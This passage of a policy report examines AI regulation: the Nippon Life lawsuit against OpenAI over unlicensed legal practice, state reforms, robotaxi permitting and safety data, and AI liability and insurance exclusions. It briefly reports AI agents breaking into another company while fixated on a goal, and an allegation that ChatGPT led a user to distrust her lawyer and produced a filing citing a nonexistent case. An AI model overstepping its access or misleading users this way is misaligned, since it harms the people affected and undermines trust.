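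By then she had started a new lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Over the following year she filed 44 motions, demands, petitions and other documents in that case, plus 14 requests that the judge accept disputed facts as established. Nippon says she produced all of them with ChatGPT's help, including one that cites a nonexistent case.

Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, aided her abuse of the court process, and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order permanently barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The order would matter more to OpenAI than the money, because Illinois defines legal practice so broadly that the company might have to stop ChatGPT from answering a large class of questions for anyone in the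 state.

So (2026) reported in *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* that OpenAI first responded that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever". In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It told the court that ChatGPT is not a person and neither has nor uses any legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*.

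OpenAI also has narrower defences, set out in *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File* by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents insurers. These are that challenging a release does not breach it, that abuse of process requires something like an arrest or a seizure of property, and that only licensed attorneys can sue over unauthorized practice in Illinois. If the judge accepts these defences, the case could end without a ruling on what a chatbot may tell people.

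Nippon replied on 3 July that a manufacturer is responsible for what its tool does. Mealey's' *Insurer Wants More Briefing After It Says Posthack Comments Show ChatGPT Intent* (2026) reported in August that Nippon had later asked to file a further brief. Nippon wanted to use OpenAI's own description of AI agents that had broken into another company while "hyperfocused" on a goal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its models only predict words. In July the motion to dismiss was on hold while the court considered whether to reassign the case because of its connection to Dela Torre's own suits. The case was still pending in October 2026.

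### The user, the adviser or the manufacturer

The argument that ChatGPT is not a person is weaker than it sounds, because Nippon sued OpenAI, which is a corporation. Kalish points out that the 1917 act on corporations is the obvious statute to use, but Nippon relied on the Attorney Act. If OpenAI wins on this point, someone else could still sue under the 1917 act.

OpenAI has a stronger argument when it says that Dela Torre acted alone. She was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do it. She decided what to file, and the judge could reject it or penalise her for it. The court rejected her motion to reopen the case in only about three weeks. Kalish compares ChatGPT to a friend, but an unlicensed friend who gave her the same advice would have broken the law, because the exemption for people who represent themselves does not cover anyone who helps them. Her right to file the papers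 therefore does not establish that OpenAI had a right to advise her on them.

Kahana would avoid this dispute by treating the case as product liability, with OpenAI as the manufacturer. A design is defective if the maker could have foreseen the harm and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. He argues that OpenAI should have foreseen that people would rely on ChatGPT in live disputes, because it had advertised that the model could pass the bar exam. His alternative design would always refuse to give tailored legal conclusions, would warn users what information it lacks about the relevant court and its rules, and would be vetted by outsiders before release. Under this theory, a court would not need to decide whether software can practise law, and a disclaimer would not excuse a dangerous design.

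Part of Kahana's argument depends on when OpenAI changed its terms to forbid users from seeking tailored legal advice. He treats the change as an admission that OpenAI knew of the risk, and dates it to October 2024, before Dela Torre consulted ChatGPT. Nippon Life dates it to 29 October 2025, almost ten months after she began consulting ChatGPT. If Nippon Life is right, the change is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time.

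Kahana's remedy is a bigger problem, because a chatbot that refused every tailored conclusion would also refuse the tenant with the eviction notice. The design would build the lawyers' monopoly into the software. The narrower complaint that ChatGPT allegedly persuaded Dela Torre to distrust a lawyer's correct answer seems easier to defend. A developer could let its system give advice and still train it to be careful about contradicting a person's own lawyer on a settled case.

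Plaintiffs are trying the same theory in medicine. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 have sued OpenAI in California, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

### Free speech as a way around the licence

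People without licences have argued, mostly without success, that the First Amendment protects their right to give advice because advice consists of words. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected this argument from the North Carolina drone operator whose maps counted as unlicensed surveying. The court treated the licensing law as a regulation of professional conduct that affects speech only incidentally, applied a fairly lenient test and upheld the law. A state could use the same reasoning against an AI company, whose product is also information that customers pay for.

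A dispute in New York is closer to the situation of legal chatbots. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train non-lawyer volunteers to help people answer debt-collection lawsuits using a simple court form. In 2022 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing its rule against the programme. An appeals court set that order aside in September 2025. It agreed that the rule restricts speech but found that the rule does not single out speech by its content, so the state has to meet a less demanding test. The court sent the case back for the judge to apply that test. Upsolve could still win, but it no longer has the protection of the 2022 order.

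Engstrom and Engstrom (2025), in *Rethinking the Lawyers' Monopoly*, write that the First Amendment has not traditionally been a powerful tool for widening access to justice, but they suspect this may soon change. Even a First Amendment win for human volunteers might not help AI companies much. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, argues that the rules for human professionals should carry over to AI. Under those rules, a state may require a licence to give advice, and the First Amendment is no defence for advice that falls below the profession's standard.

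The South Carolina branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, succeeded by a different route, through the state's Supreme Court. It had planned to train community members to advise tenants facing eviction, with tests and supervision by lawyers. According to the Pro Bono Institute's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*, the case began in federal court, which deferred to the state court on what state law allowed, and the state court let the programme go ahead in early 2024. State supreme courts usually control who may practise law, so they can grant conditional permission without ruling on the constitutional question.

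### States that have loosened the rules

Arizona and Utah have gone furthest in loosening the lawyers' monopoly. Arizona began licensing law firms with nonlawyer owners in 2021 and had licensed more than 100 by 2025. Utah opened a regulatory sandbox in 2020 for outside ownership and new kinds of provider. Several dozen firms joined, but the number fell to about a dozen after the state tightened its conditions for entry.

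Arizona's reform allows outside ownership of law firms, but it does not let software practise law. These firms must have a lawyer responsible for compliance, and the people who advise their clients still need licences. The reform matters to AI companies because they can own a firm, build its software and employ the lawyers who sign the work.

Utah's sandbox could also approve services that lawyers do not provide. Nathanael Player, director of the Utah courts' self-help centre, told Thomson Reuters that its test is whether a service is "better than the absolute nothing that people currently have". Regulators can watch complaints for signs of harm, but a low complaint rate is better evidence that fraud and missed deadlines are rare than that the advice is good, because a client who loses over a wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong.

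Colorado has kept its rule but relaxed enforcement. In September 2025 the office that regulates its lawyers adopted a policy of giving low priority to prosecuting developers of legal-help technology, according to EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. The policy resembles Utah's promise not to act against Doctronic, but it covers a whole class of developers and is less binding. It would not necessarily stop a private company from suing, as Nippon did in Illinois.

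A statute could offer firmer protection. According to minutes from Utah Courts (2026), Pera and a draft New York City Bar report propose a narrow safe harbour, modelled on the Texas law, for AI tools that make the right disclosures.

By contrast, some New York legislators were advancing a bill in March 2026 to bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The bill's effect would depend on what counts as posing. If the term covers only a false claim to hold a licence, developers could easily comply and keep answering legal questions, much as they can under California's rule on health advice. If it also covers giving advice that only a licensed person may give, any user who got a bad answer could sue, and developers would probably block such advice in New York.

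### Protection from bad advice, or from any advice

People without lawyers filed half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga. Many of them were prisoners, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday disputes, but cost keeps many other people from hiring a lawyer. A state that forbids chatbots to advise these people protects them from bad advice, but it also leaves them without any legal advice.

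In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission was settling a case with DoNotPay, which had advertised itself as a robot lawyer. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the settlement but doubted that "aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate advice, according to Thomson Reuters.

Dela Torre's experience shows the limits of this argument. A lawyer had already told her, correctly, that the case was over, so she was not choosing between a chatbot and nothing. Being "better than nothing" can justify a service for people who have no lawyer, but people who have one can use it too, and some will prefer advice that supports their view.

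She may also have given up the legal privilege that comes with a licensed adviser. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that documents a criminal defendant had made with the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude were not privileged, so prosecutors could use them. On the same day a judge in Michigan protected a self-represented woman's ChatGPT-assisted litigation materials, because she was in effect acting as her own lawyer. When people consult a chatbot about a dispute, the other side may eventually see what they typed.

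The figures on unrepresented people show a need for legal help, but they don't measure how well AI meets it. A better study would compare similar people with and without AI help and count how many in each group kept their homes or avoided a default judgment. Until someone does this, Colorado's approach looks more reasonable than a ban, because it lets people get help now and the state can reverse it if the harms turn out to be large.

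### Signing, filing and appearing in court

Even a state that tolerates AI advice reserves certain acts with legal effect for people. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a brief because a litigant's unlicensed agent had signed it, and a court today would also refuse one signed by an AI system. Federal courts require a lawyer to sign every filing, or the litigant if there is no lawyer, and the signature identifies a person the judge can punish.

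People who represent themselves can easily meet this requirement. Dela Torre could sign whatever ChatGPT wrote for her own case. She could not have signed filings for a neighbour, because the exemption covers only a person's own case. Corporations cannot represent themselves in federal court, so they need a lawyer for every filing, however good their software is.

Speaking for someone else in court is also reserved for lawyers. In March 2025 a self-represented man showed a panel of New York appeal judges a video in which an AI-generated avatar began to present his argument. The judges stopped the video at once and rebuked him for not telling them the avatar was AI-generated. He was free to make the same argument himself. Because the judges objected to the lack of disclosure, it is unclear what they would have done if he had asked first.

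Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, lawyers also have a duty to review AI output carefully before relying on it. Checking every citation and factual claim in a long brief can take hours, which limits how many AI-drafted filings one lawyer can responsibly sign.

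## Permits and safety standards for driverless vehicles

Nobody can review a driverless car's maneuvers before they happen, so governments decide in advance which vehicles may operate without a human driver, where they may operate, and whether their owners may charge for rides. In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for the vehicle, states control who or what may drive on their roads, and some cities license taxis.

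### Standards for cars that have a driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes safety standards, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, unlike the FDA, which does so for many medical devices. The standards cover the vehicle itself and include almost nothing about how well it is driven.

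Many federal vehicle standards assume a human driver. They require a gear display the driver can see, wipers that clear the driver's view, and a brake worked by hand or foot. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, still uses cars with steering wheels and pedals, so its cars can meet these standards with nobody in the driver's seat. Amazon's Zoox built a vehicle with no manual controls, and it needs an exemption from parts of eight standards.

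Zoox's existing exemption doesn't allow it to charge for rides. For that it needs another kind, under Part 555 of NHTSA's rules, which is temporary and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. To grant one, NHTSA generally has to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies with the safety standards. Zoox applied in September 2025, and the application drew more than a hundred comments. Disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported it, while organised labour was among the critics. NHTSA had not decided by the end of June 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

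The cap would restrict a successful service quite soon. If each vehicle provided 20 rides a day, 2,500 vehicles would provide 350,000 rides a week, fewer than Waymo was providing in February 2026.

### From a safety driver to paid rides in California

In California, a company needs approval from two agencies to run a paid driverless taxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the company may test with a safety driver, test without one, and then deploy its cars commercially. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and collect fares. Waymo, which began as a Google project, took almost nine years to get the approvals it needed from both agencies.

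| Date | Agency | What Waymo could now do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | DMV | Test with a safety driver |
| October 2018 | DMV | Test without a driver |
| September 2021 | DMV | Deploy with a safety driver |
| February 2022 | CPUC | Charge for rides with a safety driver |
| November 2022 | DMV | Deploy without a driver |
| November 2022 | CPUC | Give free rides without a driver |
| August 2023 | CPUC | Charge for rides without a driver |

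Waymo was also improving its software during these years, so the permits don't account for all of the time. A comparison with Arizona gives a better estimate of the delay California's rules caused. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, nearly three years before it could charge for one in San Francisco. Even that gap probably overstates the delay, because San Francisco is a harder place to drive than the Phoenix suburbs.

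Few companies in California have permits to go beyond testing with a driver. The Assembly Transportation Committee counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six with a permit to test without one. It describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit.

A company that wants to expand to new areas needs approval from both agencies again. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger territory for Waymo, including San Diego, where the company hoped to carry its first riders in mid-2026 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Waymo then asked the CPUC to accept an updated passenger safety plan (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*). The CPUC received the request on 28 January 2026 and a supplement in May, and approved it effective 14 August (CPUC, 2026). The two approvals were almost nine months apart, including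 about two months that Waymo used to prepare its application.

San Francisco has no power to refuse a robotaxi permit. After traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during a power outage, the city took its complaints to the federal government (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026). The DMV's April 2026 rules do, however, let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area for the duration of an incident (Sierra Daily News) and let police cite the cars for traffic violations (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026).

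New York City has more control because it licenses taxis, other cars for hire and their drivers. Drivers and unions have campaigned against robotaxis there and in Massachusetts and Minneapolis.

### Texas asks for much less

Under a 2017 Texas law, a company could run cars with nobody inside if it registered and insured them, fitted them with a recording device, and built them to obey traffic law. It needed no special permit, and cities could not add their own rules.

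A newer Texas law requires the company to get authorisation from the state, based largely on the company's own statements about its vehicles. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) covered the law in June, after one Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another drove into floodwater. Texas still has no equivalent to California's separate stages for testing, deployment and fares.

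Because driverless vehicles are checked so little before launch, regulators have to do more of the checking afterwards. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, another robotaxi developer, after crashes in Texas. It is examining how Avride's cars change lanes and respond to vehicles and stationary objects ahead.

### How many rides Waymo gives

Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In February it gave more than 400,000 a week across six metropolitan areas. By late October it operated in 15 US cities and listed another 15 as next, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). A few weeks later, however, CNN counted 13 operating areas.

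The number of places Waymo serves more than doubled, while its rides grew by about a quarter. New services start small, which explains part of the difference, but it also suggests that permission to enter a city isn't the main limit on ridership. The main limit may be money, since the Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported that Waymo's co-chief executive had predicted more than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. By mid-November, the company was at roughly half that.

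### How safe the cars are, compared with whom

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. It compared almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion human-driven miles in the same four areas over the same years. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

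IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at their average rate for the four areas.

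Waymo's own, larger comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). It raises the human rate for crashes with any injury because people don't report an estimated 32 percent of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

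Injury figures somewhat overstate how safely robotaxis drive, because the cars often travel empty, with no passengers to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes in the federal data involved an unoccupied vehicle. Among the more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28 percent of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of crashes involving human drivers, and empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of that gap. Waymo's pedestrian figures, which avoid most of this problem, show 93 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers.

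The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving an old car, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a careful driver in a new one. There is also too little evidence to compare death rates. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

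There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do on city streets. It offers little basis for judging other companies, because IIHS found that only Waymo published enough mileage to compare. Both comparisons exclude freeways, and Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo didn't operate on them during the period IIHS studied.

### Cruise loses its permits

On 10 August 2023, Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, both won permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

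On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for the public to use, and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. A regulator that relies on a company's own reports has good reason to treat misrepresentation as seriously as unsafe cars. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

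### Waymo leaves the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in Los Angeles in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into construction zones on California freeways. The company paused freeway rides nationwide, changed its software and resumed in late July. In June it had filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

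On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating without drivers on every freeway in the state, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions.

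The DMV did not change Waymo's permission for other streets, and the company still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. In effect, the DMV sent Waymo back to the first stage of the permit sequence for freeways only. Utah's regulators did something similar when they dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list and let the rest of the pilot continue. Restricting part of a permit lets a regulator respond to a specific weakness without closing the company's whole service in the state.

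To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable. The July software changes didn't prevent the November incursions, so the DMV has reason to ask for more than another software update.

The order applies only in California, but Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways everywhere. The pause affects five areas, three of them outside California (Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to Aguilar Prieto's CNN report, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Waymo runs the same service in all five, and a serious freeway crash in Texas would have been hard to defend after California had identified the hazard. One strict state can therefore affect how a company operates in more lenient ones, at least for a while.

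### What NHTSA has changed without Congress

NHTSA can rewrite its own standards, and during 2026 it proposed removing several requirements for vehicles that have no manual controls:

- the visible gear display, and the systems that wipe and defrost the windscreen (March)
- the tyre information on the "driver's side" (April)
- the brake control worked by hand or foot (June)

Manufacturers can't rely on these proposals until NHTSA finalises them. The agency finalised 14 deregulatory rules in June, but these mostly removed obsolete text. In July its head said it would "absolutely" consider dropping the steering wheel requirement for driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

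If NHTSA finishes this work, a company like Zoox would need fewer exemptions, and the 2,500-vehicle cap would matter much less. The revised standards still wouldn't cover how well the software drives. For example, a vehicle with no brake pedal would have to stop within the same distance as any other, but the brake standard doesn't test whether the software brakes when it should.

In June NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the Biden administration had proposed. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary scheme was too weak. By July the Trump administration was developing requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A United Nations forum had approved a global regulation on automated driving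 in June, with US support. That regulation could serve as a model, but NHTSA would have to complete its own rulemaking before any of it applied in the United States.

Trucks have a separate regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. One of its rules requires the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning devices on the road, which is impossible when no one is in the cab. The agency refused the truck developer Aurora an exemption under the previous administration, then granted a temporary waiver in January 2026 and opened it to other operators. The waiver lasts a few months, which is a weak basis for buying a fleet, and Aurora has asked for five years.

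### The bills in Congress

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated driving and let developers remove manual controls. It would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It would also preempt state rules. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11.

Preemption is the most contentious part. If only the federal government could judge how well an automated system drives, a state might lose the power to issue an order like California's, which barred a system from freeways for entering construction zones. The effect would depend largely on the final wording and on whether NHTSA was willing to act as quickly as California's DMV, which took six days.

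A House proposal would raise the exemption cap from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. The *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* would give NHTSA one year to decide on each exemption request. Under that deadline, Zoox would have had a decision on its request by September 2026.

Legislation on driverless trucks has gone further. The BUILD America 250 Act would set federal safety requirements for driverless commercial vehicles and allow federal law to preempt certain state rules. It would still require a person aboard school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May. That margin overstates support for driverless trucks, because those provisions are a small part of a bill that would authorise $580 billion for roads, bridges and transit over five years, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026).

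According to the latest accounts, from mid-2026, none of these bills had become law. Only the trucking provisions are part of a larger bill that members of both parties have strong reasons to pass.

### Why services spread without a federal statute

In 2017 the House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote. The bill would eventually have raised the exemption cap to 100,000 vehicles. A companion bill cleared a Senate committee but never reached the floor, and later attempts also stalled.

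*Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) mainly blames the lawyers who profit from car accidents. They helped stop the Senate bill because they wanted a guarantee that companies couldn't force injured people into private arbitration. But safety groups and some senators also objected, for reasons that included preemption and weak federal standards, and unions fought to keep trucks out of the bill. A national statute has to settle all these disputes together, so each group of opponents only has to block one bill.

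A robotaxi company needs only one willing state to begin operating. Waymo could put its software in a car that already met federal standards, start in Arizona and add other places as they allowed it. Each new city made a federal law less urgent for Waymo, the industry leader. Such a law would now mainly help makers of vehicles without manual controls and companies hoping to enter states that resist them. Legislators from those states are among the most likely to vote against it.

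This strategy works less well for trucks. A robotaxi can operate entirely within one metropolitan area, but a truck from Dallas to Los Angeles crosses four states, any of which can block it. California approved the testing of heavy driverless trucks only in 2026. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that other states are still writing their rules amid public wariness and litigation. Truck developers therefore have more to gain from a federal law than Waymo does.

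## Liability and insurance

A developer of self-driving trucks may have permission from every state on its route and still keep a driver in the cab, because it has to pay for crashes. Hospitals and airlines can also be liable for harm caused by AI systems that need no permit. Liability can therefore be a barrier to deployment even where no law forbids the system, especially for a company that can't get insurance.

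### Who can be liable when AI acts

*Negligence* is causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. *Product liability* makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product, and in its strict form the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. *Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, and sometimes for wrongs committed by others acting on its behalf.

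Nobody can sue an AI system, because it isn't a legal person. Suppose a hospital's triage software rates a heart attack as indigestion and the patient dies. The family could sue the developer for a defective design, the hospital (the *deployer*) for choosing or using the software carelessly, and the doctor for accepting a rating that a careful doctor would have questioned. Contracts between the three may then change who pays. For instance, a hospital may agree in an indemnification clause to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues.

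In the best-known ruling against a deployer, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong information given by the chatbot on its website. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it will probably discourage most businesses from making the same argument.

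Developers have sometimes avoided liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Human sign-off therefore protected the developer in this case, although it usually looks like a burden on developers.

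### The Tesla verdict

That defence only partly worked for Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. When he bent to look for his dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

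In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the verdict included $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive share, 82 percent of the total, matters for insurance because some states, including Florida, do not let a company insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct.

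The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argues that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard, and a trade association of property insurers joined its brief. The Washington Legal Foundation objects in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the figures above, that would cap the punitive award at about $128 million. The Chamber still lists the appeal as pending.

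If the verdict is upheld, a developer won't be able to rely on warning the human to pay attention. Even if it is reversed, the compensation might stand, and $42.6 million for one crash would still be a large sum for a start-up.

### When a small risk of a large award stops a launch

Suppose an AI service earns $4 a case after its other costs, and a serious mistake can lead to a $500,000 award. If one case in 100,000 ends that way, the company expects to pay $5 a case in awards and shouldn't launch. At one in a million, it expects to pay 50 cents and keep $3.50. It breaks even at one in 125,000.

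The company could also pay a professional $3 to check each case. If the checker catches nine in ten of the mistakes that would lead to awards, the profits are as follows.

| Chance of an award without a checker | Profit per case, AI alone | Profit per case, AI and checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | −$1.00 | $0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3.50 | $0.95 |

No law requires the company to employ a human checker, but it can only make money with the less reliable system if it does. With the better system, it makes more money without the checker. If a statute required human sign-off, the company would have to keep the checker with either system.

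A company's expected liability depends on the chance of a damages award, which may be far lower than the chance of a harmful mistake, because many people who suffer harm never sue or can't prove what caused it. A company can therefore profit from a service that does more damage than it pays for. It can also abandon a service that is safer than the human alternative if juries punish a machine's mistakes more heavily than a person's.

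### Why one model used everywhere worries insurers

Companies normally buy insurance against rare, large awards. Insurers can offer it because losses average out over many customers. A surgeon's mistake in Ohio, for example, doesn't make another surgeon's mistake in Texas more likely.

Copies of one AI model can all make the same mistake. If each of *n* cases has a loss with variance σ², and any two losses have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is

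σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

As the insurer adds cases, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρσ², so growth cannot remove all the risk unless ρ is zero.

Even a very small correlation between cases can make an insurer's average loss much more variable. In the example with one award per 100,000 cases, σ is about $1,580 per case. If the cases are independent, the average loss over a million of them has a standard deviation of about $1.58, against an expected loss of $5 per case. Suppose instead that in one year out of eleven an update introduces a flaw and awards arrive at a rate of 11 per 100,000 cases, while the other ten years have none. The long-run average is still one in 100,000, and the correlation between two cases in the same year is only 0.0001. But the standard deviation of the average loss is now almost $16, about three times the expected loss, and adding more cases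 barely reduces it.

An insurer that charged only the average would collect $5 million a year on those million cases and pay out about $55 million in the bad year. It might also see several years without a claim and conclude that it was charging too much. It can protect itself by holding more capital, capping its annual payout, or covering businesses that use different models. Each of these either raises the price or leaves the customer with some of the loss. The insurer can also refuse to cover AI.

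### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Most businesses have a general liability policy, which covers them if they injure someone, damage property or commit a wrong such as defamation. Older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm it causes. Fenwick, a law firm, compares this "silent" cover to the early years of cyber insurance, when ordinary policies seemed to cover some cyberattacks. Insurers later added exclusions to those policies and sold cyber cover separately.

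Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for the insurance industry, has produced exclusions for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) gives their proposed starting date as 1 January 2026. Insurers had asked for them, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the independent agents' association. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out the three forms:

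- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that insures a firm's products and completed work.

These AI exclusion forms apply only to generative AI, so software that just sorts scans or detects obstacles may fall outside them. They also amend general liability policies, which are separate from a doctor's malpractice insurance.

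The insurer Berkley has written a much broader exclusion, which it calls absolute, for policies that cover the liability of directors, professionals and people who manage others' money. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI, including a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. An accountant with this exclusion could lose cover for failing to notice that a client's document was AI-generated.

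Nobody has published a good count of how many policies contain these exclusions. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, was seeing more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them, but a filing doesn't show that an insurer has added the exclusion to any policy. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers were still silent on AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional-error policies. Insurers seem to be moving towards exclusion, but many businesses probably still have cover they have never had to test.

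Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who can't exclude one risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warns that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His concern is reasonable for businesses that use AI in nearly everything they do. If an employee uses a chatbot to draft one paragraph of a faulty safety manual and someone is injured, the insurer and the customer could argue for years about whether the injury arose from generative AI. When McMullin spoke in July, no leading case had settled how courts would read the exclusions.

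Insurers also point to the growing number of lawsuits. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related suits rose 978 percent from 2021 to 2025, and 137 percent in 2025 alone. A third of the suits concern patents, copyright or privacy, so the total is a poor measure of how often AI injures people.

### Policies that cover AI

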